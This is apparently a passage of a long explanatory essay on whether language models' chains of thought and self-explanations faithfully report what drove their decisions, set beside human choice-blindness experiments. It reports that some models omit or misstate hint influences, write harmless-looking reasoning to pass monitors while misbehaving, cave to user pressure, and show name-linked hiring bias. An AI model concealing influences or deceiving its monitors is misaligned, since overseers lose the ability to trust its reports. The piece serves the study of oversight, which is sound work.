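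A hint mentioned in the chain of thought is often missing from the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but it might also be ordinary editing, since most answers leave out most of the working. Either way, a rejected applicant who receives only the final answer won't learn about the influence, while an investigator with the full text might.

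The newest closed models are harder to test this way. Recent Claude models follow planted hints less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, especially wrong ones, so there are fewer switched answers to study. When they do follow a hint, their explanations acknowledge it more often if it is wrong than if it is correct, perhaps because a model can support a correct answer with sound arguments without mentioning the hint. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints fairly often, and their explanations rarely acknowledge it. Developers also now tend to publish a summary instead of the full chain of thought, and a hint missing from the summary may have been in the original.

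### Biases that nobody planted

Hints are artificial, and a model might handle them differently from influences in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. It uses 4,834 pairs of questions in which one question reverses the comparison in the other, so a consistent model must answer yes to one and no to the other.

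Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It gave the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 runs, but this time it gave the reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

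One inconsistent pair could be due to chance, so the study counts a pair as unfaithful only if it meets three conditions. The model's accuracy must be at least 50 percentage points lower on one question than on its reverse. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions must lean towards yes or towards no by at least 5%. Finally, that lean must favour the wrong answer on the question the model does worse on. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking allowance.

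These rates aren't comparable to the hint scores, because they are shares of all question pairs, while a hint score covers only the answers that a hint changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can therefore do very well on this measure and badly on hints. The low rates do show that the better models seldom contradict themselves in this way.

Changing the wording of a question might also change which facts a model recalls, even without a hidden bias, and the study can't fully rule this out. But in the median model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved the same facts and a different standard of argument, as in the river example. A reviewer who excuses an employment gap for one applicant but not for another does something similar, which is one reason to set criteria in advance.

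A larger thinking budget didn't always help. With 1,024 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 27.1% of the questions at least once because it lacked information. With 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, and the model made up reasons for answering yes or no to some questions. Most models gave slightly fewer unfaithful answers when they were allowed to reply "N/A".

Arcuschin and colleagues also plant changes, but in decisions closer to real ones. Their program asks a language model which features of hiring, loan or admissions files might sway a decision, then edits the files to add or remove each feature. It reports a feature if the feature shifts decisions but is cited in the model's reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips. Even dismissing the feature as irrelevant counts as citing it, which makes the test lenient. It still found that names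 associated with Black applicants raised interview rates by about 3 to 4 percentage points in several of the seven models. It also found influences that nobody had been looking for, such as the ability to speak Spanish, which raised one model's interview rate by 4 points without the model saying so. The other six models cited the skill openly.

### Self-reports that follow a label

An opposite test changes something that should make no difference. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task, in which every submission was rejected with a new demand. At each step the models had to describe their state and rate its unpleasantness from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that was described as clearing accumulated strain and returning the system to a neutral state, but that had no effect on the task.

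After using the tool, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect, and no effect in Claude Opus 4.5. The description affected the ratings more than the message the tool returned. The effect persisted in two of the four models even when they were told to ignore such language and rate only their progress. No model completed the task in any of the 200 runs.

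Szeider accepts that the description might have altered some internal state, which the ratings then tracked accurately. Similarly, people can report less pain after taking a sugar pill, and doctors don't conclude that they are misreporting it. The experiment also isn't direct evidence about reasons for a decision, because it studied reports of a state, which the software required at every step. Overseers can still use its narrower finding that a model can report that things are going better because of how a tool's description is worded, even when it has made no progress.

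### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can't serve as an explanation unless someone verifies it. They require a faithful one to meet four conditions:

- Changing a stated step should be able to change the conclusion.
- The conclusion must actually depend on the stated reasoning.
- The text must disclose every critical cause.
- The steps must be sound by the standards of the task.

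The last condition, soundness, fits faithfulness badly, because a model that reasons illogically and writes down its illogical steps is being faithful. The paper says soundness is not strictly required, but then lists it among the jointly necessary conditions.

Barez and colleagues also cite evidence beyond the hint experiments. In one kind of case, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 later without noting the change, so the written steps can't be how it got the answer. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a shortcut resembling a lookup table, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the carrying method taught in school. The researchers think such gaps are likely to persist because a neural network computes many things in parallel, while text can describe only one at a time.

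They also worry that researchers rely on chains of thought as accounts of how a model works. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought do this; in medical AI, the figure was 14 of 35. They still recommend chains of thought for communication and monitoring, so their thesis is milder than the title suggests.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text about a large computation has to leave things out. They tested three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the switches went unexplained. When they replaced the chain of thought in those cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, which means the original text had been contributing to the answer.

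Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's Gemma model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this to mean that a single text is often just incomplete. But an investigator usually has only one record of a real decision, and that record may well omit the hint. If every attempt had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one mention. For hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

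Their third result is that a hint can act partly through the text even when the text doesn't mention it. This is evidence against the idea that such text plays no part in the process. But if a surname had made a paragraph about an employment gap harsher, that paragraph would also be a real part of the process, and it would still mislead its readers.

The reply is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing. If a task needs more intermediate steps than the network can manage internally, the steps have to appear in the text, where an overseer can read them. A long plan to defeat a security system, for example, probably needs writing down. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Scott Emmons and colleagues, 2025) makes this optimistic case. Anthropic concedes that its own questions were too easy to test it. But training can undo the advantage.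 Barez and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded models for reasoning that passed a monitor, and the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

Reacting to a surname takes no planning, so the model can do it without writing out any reasoning. The chain of thought is therefore least informative about the kind of bias an investigator of hiring decisions is looking for.

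People rationalise too, and Barez and colleagues consider whether their standard for models is unfair. They answer that training can teach a model to hide its aims, that it is acceptable to inspect a model's workings in ways that would be wrong with a person, and that people's reasoning in critical settings can be checked against documents. The last point seems to describe what overseers of models should be doing more than how people and models differ.

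### Omission, unawareness and concealment

When asked, the shoppers denied that position had affected their choices. In most hint experiments, researchers don't ask the model for its reasons. They read the working it wrote for a quiz question and count it as a failure if the hint isn't mentioned, although nobody told the model to list its influences. A student who glances at a friend's answer and then solves the problem properly may likewise leave out the glance without writing anything false.

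Other explanations contain falsehoods. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that included the value 0.8, but an analysis of its internal processing showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get that value. If a score counts this together with simple omissions, an investigator can't use it to determine how often the stated reasons are wrong.

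The score also doesn't distinguish a model that lacks information about the hint's effect from one that withholds it. The type of hint offers a clue, because a model that was hiding something should mention the worst-looking hints least often. Young found the reverse. Models acknowledged an illicitly obtained answer key in 79.4% of switches, but a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. However, his illicit hint told the model to use the information, which invites a mention. In the Anthropic experiments, the pattern depended on the model. Claude acknowledged unauthorised-access hints more often than usual, at 41%, while R1 acknowledged them less often than usual, at 19%.

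*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a sentence into a model's chain of thought telling it to leave Einstein out of an answer where he would normally appear. The stated reason was either hatred of humans or pseudo-scientists' misuse of his name. As the title indicates, the inserted text changed the answers and the models didn't disclose it. If they had left out only the hateful reason, that would suggest concealment, since the milder one gives a model little to hide. Silence about both is consistent with either concealment or confabulation, and deciding between them takes other evidence, such as answers to direct questions or the model's activations.

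## Experiments that swap a choice after it is made

In experiments on people, the effect of a planted cause usually shows only in group totals, so nobody can tell which individuals gave a false reason. In 2005, researchers at Lund University in Sweden got around this by letting people choose between two options, secretly replacing the chosen option with the rejected one, and asking for their reasons. Anyone who answered without noticing the swap was explaining a choice they had not made.

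The shoppers in the stockings experiment knew which pair they had picked but may have been wrong about why. In a swap experiment, people can be wrong about what they picked. Researchers can use the swap to expose a false reason, but they still don't learn why someone preferred the original option.

### The face cards

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards and the participant pointed to one. The experimenter laid the cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In some rounds, the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

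In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick. He had hidden a second card, showing the other face, behind the one the participant pointed to. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so the participant picked up the face they had just rejected.

Participants objected on the spot in 46 of 354 such rounds, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26%. Each participant had either two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to look at the faces. Unlimited time helped, but even then, with dissimilar faces, people immediately noticed no more than 27% of swaps. Overall, it made no difference how alike the two faces were. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

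### Reasons for real and swapped choices

Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices. The two kinds were also about equally long, and people failed to give a reason no more often after a swap. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of cases.

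Some explanations were clearly false because they cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. Others, such as praise for a smile when the substituted face was solemn, fitted only the original face. Many would have fitted either face.

In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) analysed 391 explanations from another 80 people. They counted kinds of words and compared the meanings of the texts statistically, and again found very few differences between explanations of real and swapped choices. One person explained a real choice by the woman's "evenly sized irises". Another, holding a photo of a face they had rejected, said "there's a lot of cheeks there" and called the nose generous.

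The 2005 paper raises the possibility that people also confabulate about choices they really made. As with the matching answers about the job applicant Jill, the similarity between explanations of real and swapped choices can't establish this alone. It does show that listeners can't identify the false explanations by how confident or detailed they are.

In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a doctoral thesis from the same group, Vogel (2024) scanned the brains of 57 people while they silently explained real and swapped choices. Explaining a swapped choice produced more activity in areas that people use to interpret the behaviour of others, and no area was more active for real choices. Vogel concludes that people explain themselves with the same mechanisms they use to explain others, and that false explanations may take more effort. The extra activity was all in the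 right hemisphere, which fits poorly with Gazzaniga's proposal of an interpreter in the left. But these brain areas have many functions, so their activity alone doesn't show how people arrived at their reasons.

### From faces to politics

Researchers have also swapped choices that don't involve faces. *Choice Blindness* (2006), another Lund thesis, reports that people who chose consumer goods by taste or smell noticed no more than a third of swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that when researchers reversed people's answers to questions about moral issues, people noticed 33 to 50% of the changes at the time. Many of those who missed a change defended the opposite of what they had said.

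Before Sweden's 2010 election, the Lund group reversed people's answers to a survey on political issues and reported that voting intentions shifted as a result. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar experiment in Buenos Aires before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off. Magicians posing as researchers questioned 56 people and secretly switched their answer sheets. Participants noticed 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, and attributed the discrepancies to their own mistakes. The magicians then added up the altered answers to show that each person leaned towards the other candidate, but nobody changed their vote.

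In a larger online version, a program moved answers just past the midpoint of the scale, and participants left 55% of the altered answers uncorrected. About 5% of these participants changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of people whose answers were left alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were less confident in altered answers even when they didn't correct them. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, though some people may have consciously doubted an answer and not bothered to correct it.

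Evidence on lasting change is also mixed. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had 32 people in Singapore choose between faces on a screen and later rate each face. Participants normally rated the face they had chosen 0.68 standard deviations above the one they had rejected. The gap was 0.38 after a swap and 0.91 after they explained a real choice. When 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, these differences had disappeared. However, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) reported lasting changes in political attitudes. Even a short-lived change could matter in an investigation, because a witness who defends the wrong decision may come to favour it during the interview.

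### Did people really miss the swap?

The Lund researchers took silence as a sign that people hadn't noticed. But someone who notices the wrong face may stay silent because they think they made a mistake or don't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had shown the effect was real and not due to a fear of speaking up.

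In the first experiment of *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which then showed them the wrong photograph in eight of 30 rounds. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps while explaining their choices. When the researchers later asked whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 described the swaps. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, participants picked out 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time.

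Ten people never mentioned a swap during the task. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. If they knew the picture wasn't the one they had chosen, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces and later picked out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed about 65% of all unreported swaps, but the rate was much higher for photographs than for faces. The 29% for faces may be too low, because participants later picked out only 53% of the face swaps they had mentioned at the time. It may also be too high, because some people may have worked out which pairs were swapped only after hearing about the trick.

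The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise and mental effort. Pupils were wider after swaps than after real choices, whether or not people said anything. With faces, this was true even of swaps that people neither mentioned nor later identified. Grassi and colleagues call their results conclusive evidence of unreported detection, but a team that saw a similar effect in 2023 attributed it to extra effort without awareness. Answers to direct questions are stronger evidence of detection than pupil size, since the body may react to a mismatch that a person isn't aware of.

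Vogel's thesis includes an experiment that largely removes the motive for keeping quiet about a swap. Two hundred people chose between faces online and could press a button to say that they had preferred the other face. Those who knew nothing about the swaps missed 58% of them. Those who knew that swaps would happen, and had instructions to catch them, still missed 24%, which is hard to explain by politeness. The warning may have made people more willing to speak up or more attentive, so we can't tell from the difference how many people in the first group had noticed a swap but kept quiet.

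Some people miss the swap and others notice it but say nothing, and the proportions vary with the task. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, and little depends on choosing one. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps, and another in which people caught almost all changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in exams. A judge would probably notice if someone told her she had reached the opposite verdict in a long trial, but a reviewer who screens hundreds of similar applications is closer to the people in the face experiments.

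### What remains of the original choice

If people miss a swap because they have forgotten their choice, they should struggle to remember the original. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces on a ten-point scale. They then changed three of each person's ratings by three points, showed the ratings back and asked for reasons. Participants noticed 107 of the 264 altered ratings, or about 41%. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 41% as the share they missed.

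The researchers then revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals. Participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases. They gave the exact original in 46%, and came within a point of it in about 85%. They did not remember ratings significantly better when they had noticed the change. Their errors leaned slightly towards the altered ratings, and some people may have judged the face again instead of remembering their rating. Still, most people who had defended an altered rating could come close to the original when asked.

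Bortolotti and fellow philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued in 2021 that many participants have changed their choice and are not mistaken about it. On this view, someone who sees the other face comes to prefer it without noticing the change, and gives reasons for the new preference. This fits Taya's finding that liking shifts after a swap. It also fits several studies in which people were more likely to accept a swap when they were unsure of their choice. Grassi and colleagues agree that people change their minds, but think people usually know they have done so. One of their participants said that the two pictures looked similar "but then this one - it looks more vivid".

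If Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti are right, participants know their own minds better than the standard reading suggests, but their answers are still poor evidence about their original choices. "I chose her for her dark hair" is false if the speaker chose the blonde woman, even if he now prefers the dark-haired woman.

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues tried to help people recall their original choice. They repeated the face-card experiment with 30 people, but after one of the three swaps they returned the card face down and conducted a guided interview of 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asked participants to picture the moment of choosing and describe it step by step, with questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" The interviewer never asked why they had chosen the face, because that question invites justifications.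 Participants turned over the card only after the interview.

Participants detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after a guided interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without one. They noticed only eight of the 20 as soon as they turned over the card and recognised the rest during later questioning, some only after hearing about the trick. The interviewer knew which cards were swapped and could have given hints without meaning to, though Petitmengin and colleagues say they checked the recordings for suggestions about the faces. The result mainly shows better memory of what participants chose, although the researchers believe the method gives people access to how they decide. Someone can remember a face clearly and still be wrong about why it appealed to them.

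### Swapped judgements of AI answers

Wu (2026) applied the swap design to judging which of two language model answers is better. Developers often use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts people's preferences and guides the language model's training.

Wu recruited 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The page didn't show the answer they had chosen. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

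In one case, a participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped answer in this way. Another 34.5% fitted the answer the person had really chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. So people who miss a swap don't always invent reasons for the swapped answer. Wu suggests that people who cited their original answer had an implicit memory of it, but some may have written from ordinary memory without rereading the page. Nine people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, which fits Grassi's findings. Language models first sorted the justifications, and Wu then checked the sorting by hand.

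To find out how much wrong labels matter, Wu deliberately reversed some of the preferences used to train small reward models. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when 16% of the preferences were reversed in one model and 33% in the other. Reversing 10% lowered the first model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check could easily miss. The damage was much worse when the reversed pairs were the hardest to judge.

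Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, as expected, since such labels contain no information. But the reward model's scores kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer watching the scores would have seen what looked like progress.

The experiment with people doesn't show that they give wrong labels at the rates that damage a reward model, because Wu swapped the answers after participants had chosen, and the recorded preferences were still correct. It does suggest that asking people to justify their labels is a poor way to find errors that arise later. Wu gives the example of a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of rated AI answers. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and someone found it only by inspecting the data by hand,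 months after its release.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu gave fifteen language models a version of the same task. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice. Wu then replied as if it had chosen the other answer, saying in effect "Great, so you preferred Response A" when it had preferred B, and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the switched choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models were small or from 2025 and earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

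In a pilot test, the experimenter told DeepSeek-V3 that it had chosen a response it had actually rejected. The model corrected the experimenter in 99 of 100 cases. In the remaining case, it accepted the false claim and contradicted itself, praising Response A as focused and clear after having called it "unhelpful and repetitive".

In another condition, the models first gave only the letter of their choice, with no reasons. This made four of the fifteen significantly more likely to accept false attributions. DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting them rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false attribution, and one did better than before.

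Open pressure had a far larger effect. In this condition, the experimenter stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models that Wu tested properly, the median model switched answers 91.4% of the time. Because the message had correctly stated the earlier choice, the models switched under pressure and not because they were mistaken about what they had chosen.

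Models can also show choice-supportive bias, the tendency to judge an option more favourably after choosing it. Taya's participants showed a similar effect when they rated a face higher after explaining why they had chosen it. Wu cites a 2025 study by Zhuang and colleagues that found this bias in language models acting as evaluators. Another study found that models were overconfident in their first choices but too sensitive to criticism. Whether a model stands by a decision may therefore depend more on how someone questions the model than on the decision's merits.

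### Rereading and remembering

When Wu's participants reached the second page, the answer they had chosen was gone, and they had to rely on memory. The models still had access to the whole exchange, including both answers and their own stated choice, so a model could catch the error by reading, much as a person could with a signed note of what they had chosen. The difference between the 91% for people and the 1.5% for most models therefore doesn't show that models know their choices better.

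Even when the models gave no reasons, the letter of their choice stayed in the transcript, so a missing record doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 accepted the wrong letter about half the time. Wu's explanation is that some models compare the new claim with their earlier reasoning, and do badly when there is none. Another possible explanation is that a model defers to the user more readily when it has no written reasons to defend. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

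Deleting the first exchange wouldn't make the tests equivalent. A person who has forgotten a choice may still have some trace of it, as Sagana's participants did. A model normally has no access to an earlier conversation unless someone supplies it, so it would have nothing to compare the false claim with. Inserting words into a model's earlier answer comes closer to the card trick, because the false choice then appears as the model's own writing.

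The experiments on people therefore measure a mixture of memory, attention and willingness to object, while those on models measure how well a model uses the text it has and whether it will contradict a user. Both people and models can fluently defend a choice they didn't make.

### What a sincere defence proves

Suppose a firm's database mixes up two job applicants, and a manager asks a reviewer why she rejected someone she had in fact approved. If she doesn't remember the case well, she may find a weakness in the application and give it as her reason. Her sincere explanation would then support the false record. But it is weak evidence that she made the decision, because she might have defended the opposite decision just as readily.

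People can also be wrong when they sincerely deny making a choice. In another of Vogel's experiments, 80 people used a mouse to move a cursor to the face they preferred. In some rounds, the program pushed the cursor towards the other face but also switched the faces' positions, so people still ended up with the one they wanted. They denied having chosen it 59% of the time, with high confidence, apparently because the movement had felt wrong.

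Investigators can reduce these errors by asking "What did you decide?" before asking for reasons, so that the reviewer can try to remember her choice. An investigator who starts with "Why did you reject her?" has already told the reviewer what she supposedly decided. The results from Sagana and Petitmengin suggest that people can often recover their original choice when asked for it. With an AI system, the investigator can supply the original transcript and avoid stating or hinting at the answer.

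Careful questioning still can't establish what an agent chose if its memory is poor or its transcript is missing or altered. That requires a record made at the time of the decision and kept where neither the agent nor the questioner can change it.

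## Whether language models have access to the processes they describe

Wu's models could catch a false claim about their choice by rereading the transcript, but a transcript doesn't record how a model arrived at its preference. To report that correctly, except by a good guess, a model would need privileged access to its own computation. Researchers can look for such access more directly in models than in people, because they can record and alter a network's activations and compare the result with what the model says about itself.

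### A sum done one way and described another

Barez and colleagues give an example of a false self-explanation in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and gave carrying as its method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the model using two parallel paths instead. One path estimates the total at around 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network combines the two results and outputs 95.

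The researchers traced the sum again in the conversation where the model gave its explanation and found the same two paths. The model was right that it had combined the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the trace corresponds to carrying the 1.

Anyone who learned arithmetic at school could have given the same explanation as the model without looking inside the network. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic separately, by whatever method worked. If so, there is no reason to expect its explanations to match its methods.

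The same tools sometimes confirm what a model writes. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, the trace included the square root of 64, which also appeared in its written steps. But when it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no sign of any calculation. These are single examples, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

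### What a later answer can draw on

A model explaining an earlier decision can draw on the text so far, including its own words, and on what the network stored while processing that text. The network passes each token through a stack of layers (62 in Google's Gemma 3 27B) and stores some of the values it computes at each layer. When it processes later tokens, components called attention heads can retrieve those values, so information about what caused a decision could reach a later explanation.

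The values a model stores as it processes text add no information beyond the text itself. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that when a model's parameters are fixed, the text processed so far completely determines its internal state. Two runs of the same model with the same text therefore have the same state, but they can still diverge because the program that picks each token often does so at random. This choice affects the network only through the token picked.

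When a decision is close, chance can determine the outcome. Suppose the network gives "reject" a probability of 60% and "interview" 40%, and the program randomly draws "reject" using those probabilities. The application may explain why rejection was more likely, but nothing in the application or the network explains why this run ended in rejection, so an accurate explanation would have to mention chance.

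Shkolnikov shows that sampling tokens at random can produce answers that a model ranks lower than the alternative. He gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The usual sampling rules often exclude unlikely tokens, and they left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false. Some of these false answers were chosen even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability, so a model asked to justify one would be defending a choice made by chance.

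### A secret choice that nobody made

Shkolnikov also tested whether a model can report a choice it was supposed to have made silently. He gave the same two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", but the program inserted the "DONE" itself. At that point every run of a given model had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so any choice already made would have been the same in every run. When the models were then asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

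In another version, the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8. The models then assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When asked for the value listed under the option rather than its number, both gave the right value in all 160 cases. The models could therefore retain a secret choice when the instructions supplied one.

The explanations followed the same pattern. When the program picked a choice at random and added it to the text, the models explained that choice. When the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason (that the option was even-numbered), the models gave that reason. Shkolnikov concludes that a later explanation can rationalise a choice without showing that the stated reason caused it.

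A person who agrees to think of a number normally has one in mind, and people in the swap experiments had made a real choice before anyone swapped it. The models that invented a choice had no original one to misremember. The models that recovered a choice and its reason found both in their instructions, as any reader of the transcript could have. The experiment therefore shows that models can invent a past choice, but not whether they have access to anything beyond the text.

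### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

A test of access has to compare models with outside observers. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this in *Looking Inward*, but they compared predictions of the models' behavior instead of explanations. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its reply would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would have written "Fuji" should answer "u". It had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

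Untrained models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, since its accuracy levelled off at 35.2%.

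In a further test, the researchers changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating memorised facts about itself.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) propose a simpler explanation for results like these in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model resembles itself more than any other model, so its answers will fit its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to its own processes. A fair test would therefore compare how well the model's answers and those of a near copy fit the model's behaviour.

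They tested this with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's underlying preference between sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ is the difference between the log probabilities it assigns to them:

$$D = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

A model's stated preference, *M*, is measured by asking it questions such as which of two sentences is better English and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers. If the model has privileged access, *M* should track its own underlying preference, *D*, more closely than it tracks the *D* of a near copy. The 21 open models included some near copies, which developers had trained in the same way from different random starting values. Each model's statements tracked a near copy's preferences about as well as its own. The result was the same for predicting the next word in a text.

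The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, because Song and colleagues did not train their models in self-prediction, and Binder's models were also poor at it before training. But Binder's comparison did not include a near copy of the model being predicted, so part of the advantage in self-prediction may come from the resemblance between the predicting model and the one it predicts.

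Even successful self-prediction would not necessarily show that a model knows what causes its answers. Binder and colleagues suspect that a trained model internally works out what it would answer and then reads off the second character. That would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, for example when they had to name the protagonist of a story they would write. Similarly, a person who imagines the ballot can learn how they would vote without necessarily learning what causes them to vote that way.

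### Training accurate reports of preferences

A 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came closer to testing whether models can report the reasons for their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to randomly generated weights on different attributes, and the models could then report those weights without seeing their own choices. Further training improved the reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models so they could examine what changed inside them.

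They trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had a secret weight *p* for each of five attributes, such as noise and price. The right choice was the option with the higher value of

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

where *x*ᵢ is the option's score on an attribute and the two *a*'s are the lowest and highest possible scores. The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. The model saw only pairs of options and the right choices, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it to state the weights as numbers, and compared these with weights they had worked out from its choices.

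Because the weights were random, the models could not use common sense to guess them. Before training, most of the models reported their preferences better than chance, but the researchers suspect that they were using common sense both to choose and to describe their choices.

A 32-billion-parameter model became good at the task before it became good at describing it. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the secret weights but only about 0.25 with its own reports. After 3,000 steps, those correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to report anything. Checking only its decisions would have shown a modest improvement and missed how much better its reports matched its choices.

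Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports of the trained preferences stayed poor. Those with 4 and 8 billion parameters described preferences somewhat opposite to the ones their choices showed.

Atkinson and colleagues think whether a model reports its preferences accurately depends on where in the network those preferences sit. They built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with only one model in each pair reporting accurately, and estimated how much each layer contributed to choosing and to reporting. Both tasks relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but in the inaccurate ones choosing relied most on layer 49, while reporting still relied most on layer 38. Each layer passes its output to later layers, so a reporting mechanism may not have access to a preference that only takes effect after it. In a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported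 inaccurately, training only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers made the reports markedly better.

The experiment gives overseers reason to think that developers could train models to explain some decisions accurately. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) also cites work by Li and colleagues as an example of training models to report their internal states. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) notes that reports of the kind Plunkett studied may come from stored knowledge of a general preference rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. For example, a reviewer can know that she values experience without knowing whether it decided a particular case.

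### Planting a thought

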